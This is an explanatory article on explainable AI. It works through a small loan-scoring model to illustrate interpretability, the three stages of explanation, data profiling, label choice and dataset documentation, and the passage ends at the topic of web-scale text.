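# Explainable AI: what it is, what it is for, and how to explain data, model design and trained systems

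## What explainable AI is, what it is for, and its three stages

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the set of methods for making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, hospitals to estimate risks and courts to predict reoffending. People who build, check or are affected by these systems often want to know how a result came about. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, could already list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes the more recent work as a renaissance. That work grew quickly from 2017 on, according to a count of publications in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 contributions. In the same years DARPA, the research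 agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called XAI.

Most of the difficulty comes from machine learning. Developers choose a form of calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than writing the decision rule by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters little by little until the outputs come close to the known answers in a collection of past cases. The result, with its parameters fixed, is a trained model. It takes in a new case as a list of features, which are input variables such as income, and outputs a prediction. A model with five parameters fits on one line. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple calculations, already had hundreds of layers and millions of parameters when Barredo Arrieta and colleagues described them, and large language models have since reached hundreds of billions of parameters.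 Printing out all these numbers would not help a developer understand the model, because no person assigned a meaning to any of them.

A model can be opaque because it is complex or because its owner keeps it secret, a point Sokol and Flach take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The makers of a secret model may understand it perfectly well. In both cases the model is a black box, which means people can record its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its workings. Disclosing how a model works solves the problem of secrecy but not the problem of complexity.

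### A loan model small enough to read

Take an invented lender that scores applicants on three yes-or-no features. I is 1 for an applicant with a high income, S is 1 for an applicant with savings, and D is 1 for an applicant who already has a loan to repay; otherwise each is 0. The model is

score = 20 + 30·I + 20·S + 20·I·S − 10·D

and the lender approves every application that scores 60 or more. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant.

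| High income (I) | Savings (S) | Existing loan (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | approved |

An applicant without a high income or savings who has an existing loan scores 20 − 10 = 10, while an applicant with a high income, savings and no loan scores 20 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 90. A reader who has the formula can also see that the term 20·I·S adds points only when an applicant has both a high income and savings, so a high income adds 30 points for someone without savings and 50 for someone with them. An existing loan always lowers the score by 10 points but never changes a decision.

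If the lender publishes nothing and sends the refused applicant a one-line letter, the model is a black box to that applicant, even though its arithmetic is the same as before. An outsider who could apply for free any number of times could learn every decision by trying all eight combinations of features, but not the scores if the lender answered only yes or no. With thirty yes-or-no features, this would take more than a billion applications.

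An explanation is information about a system that lets a particular person answer a particular question about how it behaves. An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read and follow without a second method to explain it, such as the loan model when its formula is in full view. Explainability is broader because it also covers models that need a separate method to explain them, so the loan model can be explainable to an applicant even if its formula is hidden from them.

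A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the score of 10. A global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour, for example that the lender approves exactly those applicants who have both a high income and savings. An attribution is a number for each feature that says how much it contributed to a prediction. This contribution is meaningful only relative to a baseline, the reference input that the attribution method uses for comparison. With the approved applicant as the baseline, an attribution for the refused one has to divide a gap of 80 points among three features. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision, for example that this applicant would have received the loan with a high income and savings. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, so that people can read the simple one instead.

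An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model really does, and plausible if it seems reasonable to people. Even in this example, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If the lender's letter gave the existing loan as the reason for the refusal, most people would find that sensible. But it would be wrong, because without the loan the applicant would have scored 20 and still been refused.

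A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. In statistics, a proxy is a variable that stands in for another; for example, a postcode may stand in for ethnicity. The loan formula contains no protected attribute, but savings could still be a proxy for one.

### Disagreement over "interpretable" and "explainable"

Other authors use the same words differently. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms that the literature often treats as interchangeable, including "transparency", "intelligibility" and "sensemaking". Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers kept calling their models interpretable even though interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, still find no universally applicable definition of an explainable system.

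Part of this is only a difference in vocabulary, but some of the definitions conflict. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive characteristic that comes from a model's design. They define explainability as active and dependent on an audience, meaning "the details and reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear". Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, treat the two as levels of understanding, of which explainability is the more demanding. In their account, an interpretable model lets a user "understand the relationship between the input and the output", while an explainable one lets the user understand each decision and the role of the parameters in it. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, link interpretability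 to how a model reached a decision and explainability to why it did.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call a large neural network explainable but not interpretable if a surrogate model shows fairly well how its outputs vary with its inputs. Read strictly, the definitions of Benchekroun and colleagues make the same network interpretable but not explainable, because the user understands how inputs relate to outputs but knows nothing about the parameters. A buyer who asks for "interpretable AI" and a vendor who promises it may therefore mean opposite things.

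Researchers agree more that an explanation is always for somebody. Leue and colleagues compare four earlier definitions, all of which mention a recipient, either a target group or an addressee. One requires an explanation to make any representative of the group understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues choose the weaker condition because, they argue, a single piece of information seldom settles a question and explaining usually goes back and forth. They add that an explanation has a goal. They also allow the explaining system to be different from the system it explains, as is normal when a separate method explains a black box.

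### Three tests of an interpretable model

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report three tests, originally from Lipton, for judging whether a model needs a separate method to explain it. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step of the calculation makes sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can understand the training procedure well enough to reason about it mathematically, for example to prove that it always reaches the same solution.

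The loan formula is simulatable, since a person can easily work it out by hand. It is also decomposable, because each number is a count of points for something with an ordinary name. We can't judge its algorithmic transparency from the formula alone, because the lender may have fitted the numbers to ten years of repayments, or a manager may have made them up.

That is a reason to doubt Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' claim that the tests are nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They first describe algorithmic transparency as understanding how a model gets from input to output, which any simulatable model would satisfy. But they then illustrate it with a linear model's error surface, which shows how the error changes with the parameters and matters during training. For Lipton, the test concerns the learning algorithm, and on that reading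 a person can follow a model perfectly without knowing how the algorithm produced it.

Models of a readable kind usually become unreadable because they are too large. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the features, and each answer determines which branch to follow. Three levels of yes-or-no questions lead to at most eight end points, but twenty levels can lead to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. One case still takes only twenty steps, so a reader can trace why a particular applicant was refused, but nobody can keep the whole tree in view. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one for the total size of the model and one for the work of a single prediction. A very deep tree can meet the second version without meeting the first. If its questions also use complicated combinations of features, the individual steps stop making sense and the tree loses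 decomposability too.

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) turned this into an exercise in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial at a machine-learning conference. They had the audience follow a small decision tree and clap or stomp according to where it led, then moved on to larger trees. At the largest, they asked what the system's overall logic was and which feature mattered most. They then made the same point about long lists of if-then rules, another supposedly readable format.

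A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. With 5,000 features, that is 5,000 multiplications for one applicant, too many for a person to simulate. Decomposability can also fail, even though each weight belongs to one feature. Developers often build features out of other features until the names mean nothing to an outsider. A weight also depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who takes each of 5,000 weights as the effect of its feature will be wrong about many of them. Such a model may keep only its algorithmic transparency, because mathematicians can prove things about how its training converges.

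A model's family therefore does not determine whether it is transparent. Lipton argues that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a network with a single neuron as simulatable. They judge that multi-layer networks, and ensembles that combine the predictions of many trees, fail all three tests. Researchers have long disagreed about how much accuracy a developer gives up by insisting on a model that passes.

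Whether a model is interpretable depends on the audience as well as the model. Sokol (2023) points out that a model may be interpretable to its engineers and to technically trained domain experts but meaningless to other people. The way a number is presented can also affect how well people understand it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies, which are counts such as "3 out of 100".

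### Who wants an explanation, and for what

How much understanding is enough depends on what a person wants to do with it. Kim and Doshi-Velez define enough as "knowing enough for your downstream tasks" and deny that anyone can understand every detail of a model for every case. They think the need for understanding arises when the problem statement leaves something out. Lipton has a similar diagnosis and gives hiring as an example. An employer wants an algorithm to serve productivity, ethics and legality, but a developer cannot directly optimise ethics and legality. The model then scores well on accuracy, but the employer still lacks something that accuracy does not measure and more data would not supply.

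Explainable AI methods can be applied at three stages of a system's life. Pre-modelling explainability means examining, documenting and preparing the data so that people understand what a model will learn from. Explainable modelling means choosing or designing a model that is interpretable or that produces explanations as part of how it works. Post-modelling explainability, or post-hoc explanation, means explaining a model after it has been trained.

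| Goal | Who has it | Question about the loan model | Stage that can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer | Why does the model refuse people who would have repaid? | Pre-modelling for gaps and errors in the records; post-modelling for the features behind each mistake |
| Justifying and contesting a decision | Affected person, and the staff who have to defend the decision | Why 10 points, and what would have led to approval? | Explainable modelling if the applicant may see the formula; otherwise post-modelling |
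| Compliance | Regulator, and the lender who answers to it | Can the lender give every refused applicant the true reasons? | Explainable modelling or post-modelling, with documents from pre-modelling as the record |
| Auditing | Auditor | Does the model behave as the lender describes it? | Post-modelling, or direct reading if the auditor has the formula |
| Finding bias | Auditor, regulator, developer | Are savings a proxy for ethnicity, and do they decide cases? | Pre-modelling for the link in the data; post-modelling for its effect on decisions |
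| Learning from the model | Domain expert, here a credit analyst | Does income matter more to people who also have savings? | Explainable modelling; for a black box, a global explanation after training |

Detecting bias is the goal that most clearly needs more than one stage. It takes data on the applicants to see whether savings correlate with ethnicity, and the formula to see whether savings affect decisions. Compliance depends on what the relevant law requires, which varies by country and type of decision.

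People with different goals can also use different kinds of understanding. Sokol and Flach borrow a distinction between functional understanding, which is enough to operate a thing, and structural understanding, which includes how and why it works. Someone who knows that flipping a switch turns on the lamp has functional understanding, and an electrician has structural understanding as well. The refused applicant mostly needs a functional understanding of which changes would lead to approval, while a developer looking for a fault needs structural understanding. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) similarly describes a toolkit of explanation methods for users as different as data scientists and loan applicants.

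Paterakis and colleagues sort users by their knowledge of data analysis and give typical questions for each group. A domain expert asks, "Is the model good?" A data analyst, who has to justify results to that expert, asks whether the model has merely memorised its training cases. A data scientist asks whether its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning whether events with a predicted chance of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Paterakis and colleagues say the field has an "expert-centric bias" because data scientists have built most explanation methods for people like themselves. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is consistent with this. The goal they found most often was extracting information about a model's inner relations, followed by reusing or improving the model. They list only fourteen works that pursue fairness and one that pursues privacy.

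Lipton is sceptical of trust as a goal, though many authors would rank it first. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, good enough test results should produce it without any explanation. Trust could also mean feeling at ease, but an explanation that produces this feeling might serve no other purpose. It is more useful to define trust as knowing in which cases a model tends to be right, so that a person can decide when to hand over control. Developers and auditors already want to know something close to this, and it is easier to check than a feeling.

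Some situations call for less explanation, or none. Kim and Doshi-Velez name decisions without significant consequences, problems that people have already studied thoroughly, and systems that users might game. In credit scoring, for example, Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay. An applicant who learns that savings add 20 points could likewise deposit a relative's money for a week. The risk of gaming is a good reason to explain less about features that are easy to fake, but a much weaker one for income, because an applicant who earns more really does become a safer borrower.

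### Where the three stages come from, and where authors draw the lines

The names of the stages appear in Bahador Khaleghi's *The How of Explainable AI* (2019), a series of articles on the website Towards Data Science with one part for each stage. At least two years earlier, Kim and Doshi-Velez had divided methods into those used before, during and after building a model. Benchekroun and colleagues proposed their version in 2020 as a step towards a standard. Minh and colleagues' review, *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2022), groups methods under pre-modelling explainability, interpretable models and post-modelling explainability. Pastor's university lecture slides, *Explainable AI*, also present the stages and cite Khaleghi.

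The three stages have not received equal attention. Khaleghi called the first two "relatively minor areas of interest" compared with explanation after training. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) places all three stages in a model's development but concentrates on the last two. Pastor says the imbalance exists because most high-performing models are black boxes, and the model has already been built by the time anyone asks for an explanation.

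Researchers who use the same three headings do not always put the same methods under them. Benchekroun and colleagues define pre-modelling explainability as the study of the input. They include plots of the data and counts of each class, but also DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks. DeepLIFT feeds a network the case in question and a reference input, compares the activation of each neuron in the two runs, and passes the differences back through the layers to give every feature a score. Although this requires an existing network, they classify DeepLIFT as pre-modelling because it works by varying the data. LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that also vary the inputs of a trained model, go under post-modelling explainability in the same paper because they build an approximation of the model. The scheme therefore sorts methods by what they work on (the data, the model itself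 or a stand-in for it), although its headings suggest an order in time.

A simpler rule is to sort methods by what must exist before they can run. A summary of past loans needs only the records. A limit on the number of features in a formula needs a model that is still being designed. DeepLIFT needs a trained network, so it belongs to the post-modelling stage. Some overlap remains under any rule, and Kim and Doshi-Velez warned that their categories were not mutually exclusive. For example, a small tree that imitates a neural network is a post-modelling explanation of the network and also an interpretable model.

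*Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects to the three-stage division itself, arguing that it omits several ways of building domain knowledge into training and does not address what it means to understand a model. The paper also treats "post hoc" and "post-model" as different terms, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use them for the same thing. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey that adopts the three stages to give practical guidance, cites the philosopher Timo Speith's warning that confusion over taxonomies may delay the social benefits of XAI.

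A more basic objection, which applies only to pre-modelling explainability, is that studying data doesn't explain any model. Two developers can train different models on the same loan records, one with the term 20·I·S and one without, and no one can tell from the records which model produced a given refusal. Benchekroun and colleagues concede that data exploration "does not directly explain a model", but reply that it helps a user understand some of the model's behaviour. For example, someone who knows that a class is rare in the data can see why the model handles that class badly.

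A medical case that Lipton retells strengthens the reply. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. A doctor who read the model could find this rule but not the reason for it, which was that patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so had died less often. This fact about how the data came about also made the model dangerous, because a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. Data can therefore show why a model came to do what it does, sometimes when nothing else can, although the objection is right that they cannot show what it does.

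Paterakis and colleagues think that three stages are too few. They divide explanation into six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel that communicates these to the user. They compared thirteen earlier surveys and found that most concentrate on explaining predictions. They name four that deal with the data, and found even less coverage of the quality of results, such as robustness and fairness. This comparison shows what reviewers chose to cover, which is only indirect evidence of what methods exist.

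Data and output correspond closely to the pre-modelling and post-modelling stages. The communication channel, a proposed language model that adapts explanations to each user, applies to every stage. The three-stage scheme most easily misses the set-up of the analysis, which covers choices such as what exactly to predict, which measure of success to optimise and how to test the result. In one example, a system tells a user with breast cancer data that the task is to classify patients as having cancer or not, and explains why its measure of success gives weight to finding the positive cases.

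In the loan model, the threshold of 60 is a choice of this kind. An applicant with a high income, no savings and no existing loan scores 50 and is refused. With a threshold of 50, the same score would have led to approval. The number 60 is not in the repayment records and would not appear in an attribution of the 50 points, so the applicant has to ask the lender who chose it and why.

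## Examining and documenting the data before training

A lender can find many of a future loan model's faults by examining its own records before training begins. Pastor's *Pre-modeling Explainability*, another set of lecture slides, divides this stage into exploring the data, describing them for other users and preparing features that people can understand. This stage should also include checking whether the label (the known answer that the model learns to predict) measures the right thing, and identifying which cases in a large dataset are typical.

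### Profiling the data by group

Profiling means computing summary statistics for every column of a table. Pastor lists the mean, standard deviation, percentage of missing values and outliers. Tools such as ydata-profiling and FACETS compute these and plot distributions and correlations. An analyst should also profile each group of people in the data separately, because a fault that affects one group may not be visible in the statistics for the whole dataset.

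Suppose the lender has records on 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 60% of each group have savings. The savings field on the application form is blank for 5% of group A and 30% of group B. Within each group, people with and without savings leave it blank equally often. When the lender's software loads the forms, it stores every blank as "no savings".

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
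| People with savings | 600 | 600 |
| Blank savings fields | 50 | 300 |
| Blank fields of people with savings | 30 | 180 |
| Recorded as having savings | 570 (57%) | 420 (42%) |
| Recorded as having no savings | 430 | 580 |

The recorded rate of savings across all 2,000 people is 49.5%, which looks unremarkable. But the recorded rates for the two groups differ by 15 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal. Among people recorded as having no savings, 7% of those in group A and 31% of those in group B do have savings. The software has made recorded savings a weak proxy for group membership, since their correlation with group is 0.15 when the true correlation is zero.

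A profile of the stored table would show no missing values, because the software has overwritten the blanks. The gap between 57% and 42% is therefore only a clue, and it could reflect a real difference in wealth. To find out, an analyst has to go back to the original forms and count the blanks in each group. This requires no model and takes much less work than discovering the fault later through the gap in approvals it causes.

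How to repair the data depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians call values missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to anything, missing at random if the gaps depend only on information in the records, and missing not at random if they depend on the missing values themselves. The loan data are missing at random, because the gaps depend on the group and not on savings. Deleting the incomplete records would restore a rate of 60% in both groups, but the lender would lose 30% of its data on group B and only 5% on group A. Filling each blank with the most common answer, "has savings", would produce rates of 62% for group A and 72% for group B, reversing the false difference between the groups. Adding a third value, "not recorded", would keep all the lender's information. However, 300 of the 350 people with that value belong to group B, so a model could use it as a proxy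 for the group.

If people without savings left the field blank more often than others, deleting the records with blanks would lead the lender to overestimate savings. The lender could not detect this from the records, because they don't contain the missing answers. It would have to contact some of the people who left the field blank and ask.

Analysts should also check amounts such as income for outliers. A common rule takes the range of the middle half of the values and flags anything more than 1.5 times that range beyond either end. If the middle half of applicants earn between 24,000 and 48,000, the rule flags every income above 84,000. An income of 450,000 may be a surgeon's salary or a typing error for 45,000, so the analyst should look at the applicant's form before deleting the value.

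### Checking what the label measures

A dataset can be complete and correct and still use the wrong label for the task. In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes with extra nursing and appointments (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

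Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of claims, without using race. These predictions were about equally good for both groups. At the median score, for example, costs the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

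However, the programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, and these needs differed between the groups. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to interactions between patients and the health care system. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients.

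To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which no algorithm would know in advance, so a second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. They trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, and compared the top 3% of patients ranked by each. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive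 patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same input features and training process. A count of diagnosed conditions is also only a proxy for health, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the gap is larger than the study measured.

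The researchers studied an algorithm already in use, but their key comparison, between costs and illness, needs no model, so the developer could have made it from patient records before training. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels on a small sample. Its test used 1,024 patients, balanced by race, or 3% of the available data.

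The lender should ask the same question about its own label. If the label is "repaid the loan", it exists only for people the lender approved in the past, and the records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If the label is "missed a payment", it may partly reflect which customers the staff gave an extra month to pay.

### Summarising a large dataset by examples

Summary statistics describe one or two columns at a time, so they do not show what a typical applicant looks like. Actual cases can. A prototype is a case that represents many others, and a criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that people need both to understand a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the full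 data. It measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For m prototypes z and n cases x, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives its square as

MMD² = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, and the second is twice the average similarity between prototypes and data. The last term depends only on the data and stays constant. A low MMD² therefore requires prototypes that resemble many cases but not each other.

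The method starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that lowers MMD² the most. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper, explains that under certain conditions on the kernel this greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. To find criticisms, the method then computes a witness function for every remaining case:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ)

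A case's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes measures how well the prototypes represent cases of that kind. A value far from zero means that the prototypes give such cases too little or too much weight.

An example with ten loan applicants illustrates the calculation. The similarity of two applicants is 1 if all three features agree, and it halves for each feature that differs.

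| Kind of applicant | Number | MMD² as first prototype | MMD² as second prototype | Witness value after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, savings, no loan | 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.0125 |
| No high income, no savings, existing loan | 4 | 0.52 | 0.0325 | −0.0625 |
| No high income, savings, no loan | 2 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.125 |

The first prototype is an applicant with a high income, savings and no loan, because that choice gives the lowest MMD². The second is an applicant of the opposite kind, which reduces MMD² from 0.42 to 0.0325. The witness value is then furthest from zero for people who have savings but no high income, so one of them becomes the criticism. When the method chooses several criticisms, an extra term rewards variety, because the list could otherwise fill with near-copies of one unusual case.

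Other methods define a good summary differently. In Bien and Tibshirani's approach, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), each prototype covers the cases within a certain distance. The method tries to keep three numbers low together: cases that no prototype of their own class covers, cases that a prototype of another class covers, and prototypes. ProtoDash, from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives each prototype a weight that shows how much of the data it represents. It can also pick cases from one dataset to represent another, such as past applicants who represent this year's. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* lists ProtoDash in its toolkit as a way of explaining data, but also suggests it for loan officers who want to compare an approved applicant with similar earlier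 ones.

The evidence that criticisms help people is weak. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, which Jitkrittum reproduces, four men had to assign a new animal picture to one of six groups. They were right in 87.5% of cases with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen pictures and 56% with all the pictures. The standard deviation with prototypes alone was 41 percentage points, and Jitkrittum questions the small number of participants. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), which used examples to summarise what a model had learned, the mean score was 50.6% with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms and 53.2% with its prototypes alone, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 3 points. Data analysts still have a reason to look at criticisms, which point to unusual cases worth checking.

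Neither kind of example would reveal the fault in the savings field. Once the software has stored a blank as "no savings", no measure of similarity can distinguish that record from the record of a person without savings.

### Datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels

The person who knows about a dataset's missing values is often not the person who trains the model. Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet has questions about who made the dataset and why, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it should and should not be used for, and how it will be distributed and maintained. Bender and Friedman's data statements describe the language varieties in a collection of language data and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators. A dataset nutrition label is a short standard summary,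 modelled on food labels, that includes computed items such as statistics and plots of pairs of variables.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording in the datasheet how the creators filled in missing values, why they chose that method over deletion, and what the filled cells now mean. A useful entry for the loan data would be "Savings blank for 5% of group A and 30% of group B; stored as 'no savings'." *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) requires its datasheet for clinical text to include the rate of missing values in each field.

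Few dataset creators provide this information. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduce machine learning datasets. It looked for 30 items from Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets, and found 64% of them on average. People checked the results for 102 papers, while a language model alone labelled the other 500.

| Item | Present in the 102 checked papers | Present in the other 500 papers |
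|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Cleaning and formatting steps | 94% | 96% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Period of data collection | 26% | 21% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |
| Method of filling in missing values | 4% | 2% |

Some of these datasets may have had no missing values to report, so the last two rows probably overstate the neglect. Even so, the item that would reveal the loan fault is among the least often documented.

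Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, which first appeared in 2023. Half of the pages had information about missing values, 39% described sampling, cleaning or labelling, and 2% named uses to avoid. The figure for missing values was 100% on the repository OpenML and 0% on Hugging Face. They found that creators tend to supply an item when the repository's form has a field for it, which suggests that requiring a field works better than giving general advice. Hugging Face provides a template called the dataset card, but creators complete its sections on responsible use less than 2% of the time, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), as cited by Arda and colleagues.

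Medical datasets are also often poorly documented. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found no description of the study population in 41% of competition tasks, while 30% reported the distribution of sexes and 5% reported a sufficiently detailed distribution of ages. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes its own standard, gave four well-known imaging datasets an average score of 8% for documenting the origin of their annotations.

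NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required dataset submissions in 2026 to include Croissant files with responsible-AI items. Language models can draft these files, but the best system that Arda and colleagues tested scored only 0.709 out of 1. The systems tended to fill in items that the dataset's paper did not mention. A draft could describe steps that never took place, such as careful treatment of missing values, so the dataset's creators have to check it.

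### Features that people can understand

Lenders usually choose, combine and transform the columns of their raw records before training a model, and these choices determine which terms a later explanation can use. The ICO's *Task 2*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, advises organisations to limit transformations that turn readable inputs such as age into abstract ones. However, most ways of simplifying a feature to make it more readable discard information.

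Feature selection removes whole columns. Pastor suggests letting domain experts choose the important features, or keeping one feature from each correlated set. If savings and home ownership usually go together, the lender might keep only savings. It then can't identify applicants for whom the two differ, such as a homeowner without savings. An explanation that mentions savings may also be misleading, because the feature now partly stands for home ownership.

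Binning replaces a number with a range, for example an exact age with "young", "adult" or "senior". The loan model's high-income feature is also a bin. If it starts at 40,000, the model treats incomes of 41,000 and 400,000 as the same. But if two applicants with savings and no existing loan earn 39,900 and 40,100, the first scores 40 and the second 90, so the lender refuses the first and approves the second.

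Domain-based variables combine columns into a quantity that specialists already use. A credit analyst immediately understands the ratio of monthly debt payments to income. But payments of 500 on an income of 2,000 give the same ratio as payments of 5,000 on an income of 20,000, although the second applicant has far more left to live on. Averages over time lose the order of events. An account that grows steadily from 0 to 1,000 has the same mean and standard deviation as one that shrinks steadily from 1,000 to 0.

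Some transformations keep the information but make it harder to read. Scaling incomes to a range from 0 to 1 is reversible if the lender keeps the original minimum and maximum. A separate yes-or-no column for each town also preserves everything but adds many columns. Replacing each town with its share of applicants merges towns that have the same number of applicants. Replacing it with its average repayment rate merges towns with equal rates and builds the label into the feature.

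### Explaining the preprocessing itself

Software now makes many of these choices automatically. *PreXP* (Samuel and Sharaf, 2025) presents a tool that profiles a table, fills in missing values, converts categories to numbers, scales columns and logs each step. When a user asks why it treated a column in a certain way, the tool finds the relevant log entries and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

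Ten participants prepared datasets first by hand and then with the tool. The average time fell from 33.43 to 1.86 minutes, which shows the benefit of automation rather than explanation. Accuracy rose for some of the models trained on the prepared data and fell for others, including all three trained on a loan-approval dataset. The accuracy figures may be unreliable, because each model's figures for stroke prediction and course recommendation are identical to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

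PreXP sorts missing values by whether they are missing at random, but the recorded data alone cannot rule out that a value's absence depends on the value itself. If a log entry contains only the action, such as filling a column with its median, the language model has to supply the reason, which may be plausible but not the actual one. PreXP would also have missed the loan fault if the lender's own software had replaced the blanks before the lender uploaded the table.

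The ICO describes a more formal record, based on a standard called PROV, that links each decision to the data, people and processing steps behind it. A lender could use this record to trace the entry "no savings" back to a blank field and to the program that changed it. The ICO says nobody has yet built explanations of the model itself from such records.

Examining the data before training can't show how a model will use it, since developers can train different models on the same records. If the lender stores blanks as "not recorded", a profile can show that this value has a correlation of 0.33 with group B, but not whether a model will use it. Correlations also don't show what causes what. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset.

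### When the data are web-scale text

Developers train large language models on collections of text too large for anyone to read in full. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words. Reading a random sample can reveal common features of the data but will often miss rare ones. If one page in 100,000 contains a certain kind of harmful text, a collection of a billion pages would contain about 10,000 such pages, but a random sample of 1,000 pages would have only about a 1% chance of including any.

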